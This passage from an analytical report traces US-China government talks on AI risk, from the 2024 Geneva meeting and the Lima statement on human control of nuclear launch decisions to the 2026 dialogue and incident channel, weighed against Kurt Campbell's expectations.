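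Campbell had been hearing this from Xi for years. At the China Town Hall, he recalled that around the time of the 2022 Bali summit, Xi had talked about the Soviet Union pulling its machinery out of China in the 1950s. Campbell took the message to be that China would persevere whatever others withheld. Trump's comments after the Beijing summit also support Campbell's reading. According to Fudan University, Trump said China had not approved purchases of the H200, an advanced chip from the American company Nvidia, because "they want to develop their own". If Xi is set on self-reliance with or without export controls, the controls can only delay China, and the case for them depends on what the United States does with the extra time.

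The sweeping chip restrictions that Washington introduced in October 2022 did not stop the two governments from meeting. While they were in force, Xi agreed to the talks, sent a delegation to Geneva and accepted the Lima statement. But they took up part of the one formal meeting and gave Chinese officials a reason, or an excuse, not to discuss runaway AI. Neither government has publicly blamed the restrictions for the lack of a second round under Biden.

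Events in 2026 may lend some support to Beijing's complaint, but they don't settle the question. The United States had eased restrictions on chip sales by the time the two governments agreed to resume AI talks. However, officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted the new discussions. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion" at the Beijing summit, according to Fudan University.

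The same events count against Risch's prediction that dialogue would constrain American policy. A Republican administration loosened the chip rules, and Sullivan said that when it took office it had shown little interest in continuing the AI talks. Campbell attributed the change to Sacks's theory about sales, not to a wish to protect a dialogue.

How much the export controls hinder talks probably depends on the subject. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union and still signed arms control treaties with it. Similarly, China would not have to give up chips or slow its AI research to promise that humans will decide on any nuclear launch. Talks about the most advanced AI systems are harder to separate from the controls, because the chip rules make those systems harder for China to build.

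## What the talks produced, set against Campbell's expectations

In June 2024 Campbell suggested that China might discuss nuclear questions other than the size of its arsenal, and he named AI in nuclear command and control as a danger both countries recognised. Less than five months later, Xi accepted the Lima statement on that subject. The two governments had also agreed in August to hold a second round of AI risk talks, but it never took place, and they did not agree to new talks until 2026.

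### How the two governments reached the Lima wording

The United States had publicly asked for the pledge before the Geneva meeting. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an official in the State Department's arms control bureau, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had all committed to leaving any decision on nuclear use to humans. According to Fox News, he said Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". Campbell, also of the State Department, raised the subject seven weeks later.

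China agreed to the statement only after more than a year of negotiation, according to Sullivan's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He wrote that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China could not accept it from Washington without visibly departing from Moscow's position.

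If Sullivan's timing is right, the negotiation began by about the time of the Woodside summit and was still going on in June, when Chhabra said that China had not agreed. Campbell was therefore probably describing a subject his colleagues were already negotiating. That makes his remark less impressive as a forecast, though he picked the right subject while the outcome was still in doubt.

Unofficial talks may have helped. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been bringing together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who led the American group, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the experts had agreed on several points, including human control of nuclear launch decisions. This was an area of overlap, though Chhabra had said that such discussions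 found little on the leading risks. The influence of the experts' agreement on Xi is hard to judge because Washington was pressing for the same principle through official channels and Kahl had an interest in crediting his own project.

The Geneva meeting's contribution is also unclear. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits it with producing the Lima statement. Sullivan, however, wrote that Geneva had no significant results, but that the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, concluded that the meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress" because the two delegations had come to discuss different things. Geneva was probably one step in a negotiation that mostly happened elsewhere.

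### What the statement commits each side to

The Lima statement affirmed a need for human control, which CNAS paraphrased more firmly as an agreement that humans "would always make the final decision". The statement is a political declaration without a treaty or any penalty for breaking it. At a minimum, it means neither country should let a machine order a nuclear strike on its own. Sullivan had seen no imminent risk of that, so the statement probably didn't require either military to change its practices.

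The US-China statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover the steps before that decision. An AI system could warn of an attack, recommend targets or rank the options given to a president, while a human still made the final choice.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines for using AI in these systems and on detailed procedures for assessing the risks. He would also extend the principle to Britain, France and Russia. Britain and France have already pledged to follow it, so the important step would be getting Russia to commit.

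Biden and Xi did not define "human control." It could mean only that a person has to approve a launch, or also that the person must have enough time and information to refuse. The experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had run into the same problem early on, and they published a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024, three months before the Lima meeting. One of them, Dong Ting of Tsinghua, recalled that everyone agreed on the need to manage risks, but the group kept returning to what those risks were.

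Verification is harder still. Sullivan pointed out that missiles and warheads have signatures other countries can detect, but it is very difficult to determine everything an algorithm can do. To check compliance with the Lima statement, inspectors would need access to launch procedures that each country guards closely, and the software could change after they left.

Experts disagree about how much such a promise is worth. Sullivan considered it significant because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing for leadership in AI. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, who wrote the CNAS commentary, wanted working-level experts to define the promise in concrete terms. They acknowledged the sceptics' objection that agreements on military AI could bind the United States more tightly than China, which had a poor record of keeping commitments such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity.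 They replied that the United States already had a policy on military AI, so its diplomats could promote responsible behaviour without constraining American capabilities.

That reply works well for the Lima statement, because the United States had already made the same promise and so gave up nothing new. But it could not check whether Xi kept his promise. The statement's practical value therefore depended largely on whether the two governments followed it with more detailed talks.

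### The second round

Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had agreed to more talks when they met in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, they agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue "timely", but the release gives no date. Wang also told Sullivan that the United States should stop its "economic and technological suppression of China". China still objected to American restrictions, but it did not publicly make lifting them a condition for meeting again.

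The second round almost certainly never happened. AI Safety in China wrote in May 2026 that the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since May 2024. According to CNAS, China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no further discussions followed. Neither government has publicly explained why the second round lapsed. Biden had less than five months left in office when Sullivan and Wang agreed to it, and officials may have put their remaining effort into the Lima statement.

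The AI risk talks lasted one day and did not continue after the change of president, which bears out Campbell's doubts about dialogues that lacked "institutional viability". The outcome also counts against Risch's fear that Beijing would tie up American officials in working groups, since a single meeting could hardly have done that.

### New talks under Trump

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun discussed the agreement at a briefing on 19 May. The official Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the talks would develop best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks.

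Singer saw better prospects than in 2024 because China had started to invest in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said their results resembled his company's.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials argued talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, still called the dialogue "proposed" on 14 July, after Bessent's eight weeks had passed. They wanted a modest exchange of technical practices, excluding export controls, between delegations that paired senior officials with technical experts.

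The two governments discussed AI again in New York on 20 September, during trade talks led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence about AI, at the end. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

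Xi then visited Washington for a two-day summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments instead separately published matching commitments, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each government announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The main differences were that the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November".

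Beijing now described the talks in almost the same words as Washington, including the risks it had left out after Woodside. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That agreement was closer than the AI incident channel to what Campbell had asked for in June 2024, because he had been worried about collisions between ships and aircraft.

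Bessent described the plans in more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side could alert the other directly to a serious incident. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Campbell had complained in 2024 about earlier hotlines that nobody in China answered, and an unstaffed channel would have the same problem.

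Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But this is one American official's account, and it is imprecise because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations.

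It is unclear from Bessent's account of Shenzhen whether the formal AI dialogue met there as planned. Brookings' notice for a 23 November event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), describes the two countries as "moving forward" with both the dialogue and the incident channel. Both arrangements formally existed by late November, but there was little public evidence that either was working.

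These events support Campbell's view that the two countries could agree on human control of nuclear weapons before they agreed on much else about AI, and his belief that talks could continue alongside export controls. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department took new steps to limit China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding on military AI.

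The agenda in 2026, however, was closer to the broad description of the talks that Chhabra gave in June 2024 than to Campbell's focus on military danger. The new dialogue is largely about testing powerful models and keeping them from criminals and terrorists. Beijing apparently considered such risks academic in 2024, but that view now looks mistaken, and China's own researchers test for them.

### Campbell on Chinese diplomacy since leaving office

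Campbell does not appear to have publicly reassessed the AI risk talks, though he has said a good deal about diplomacy with China since January 2025. In April 2025 he and Rush Doshi argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should match China's size by combining its strength with that of its allies. That July he discussed American diplomacy and his Chinese counterparts on a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The summary in CSIS's *Kurt Campbell on China Strategy and Diplomacy* does not list AI among the subjects.

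Campbell and Sullivan discussed China in a March 2026 webinar for the Harvard Kennedy School (2026), but neither brought up Lima or Geneva, even though Sullivan had published his account of the Lima negotiation two months earlier. Campbell talked instead about the chip restrictions Trump might lift and how poorly the administration had prepared for the Beijing summit. He said the National Security Council, which normally brings together the government's competing views on China, had "essentially been demobilized".

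Preparation was also a main subject of his May 2026 interview with The Asia Group. He said Chinese officials want lengthy preparation, and reassurance that their leader will not lose face, before they let him meet a foreign counterpart. He compared their planning of the first handshake, down to the number of steps each leader takes, to planning a wedding. He thought they had probably been more anxious about Xi's 2023 visit to California than about receiving Trump in Beijing, where they controlled the arrangements.

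Campbell said that on substance, Chinese officials preferred to tell the Americans that "the ball is in your court" and wait for a proposal. Although Campbell did not make the connection himself, the Lima negotiation fits this description, since Washington made its own pledge first and then asked Beijing to match it.

Campbell thought Xi had become confident enough to do without some of the preparation for summits when dealing with Trump, who makes many decisions on the spot. He also said the American national security adviser and a senior Chinese foreign policy official had traditionally arranged these summits, but Bessent now dominated the American side. Bessent and He Lifeng have also discussed the AI dialogue, alongside tariffs. Economic officials may be well placed to discuss attacks on banks, but they are less obviously suited to working out what human control of nuclear weapons requires.

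In an interview with Elizabeth Economy for the Hoover Institution (2026), recorded on 14 May, Campbell traced his wariness to the 1990s, when he managed military exchanges with China at the Pentagon. He remembered "a deep abiding, profound suspicion of the United States" among almost all the Chinese officials he dealt with. He said he had sometimes felt alone even in Democratic administrations, because he was more sceptical than colleagues who mainly wanted a good meeting with the Chinese. He also disputed China's reputation for patience and expected the country to overreach in the next few years.

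In the Asia Group interview, Campbell said he would be comfortable if Trump and Xi compared views on keeping the peace and on large issues such as energy and AI. He said he would start to worry if they discussed lifting restrictions on AI capabilities.
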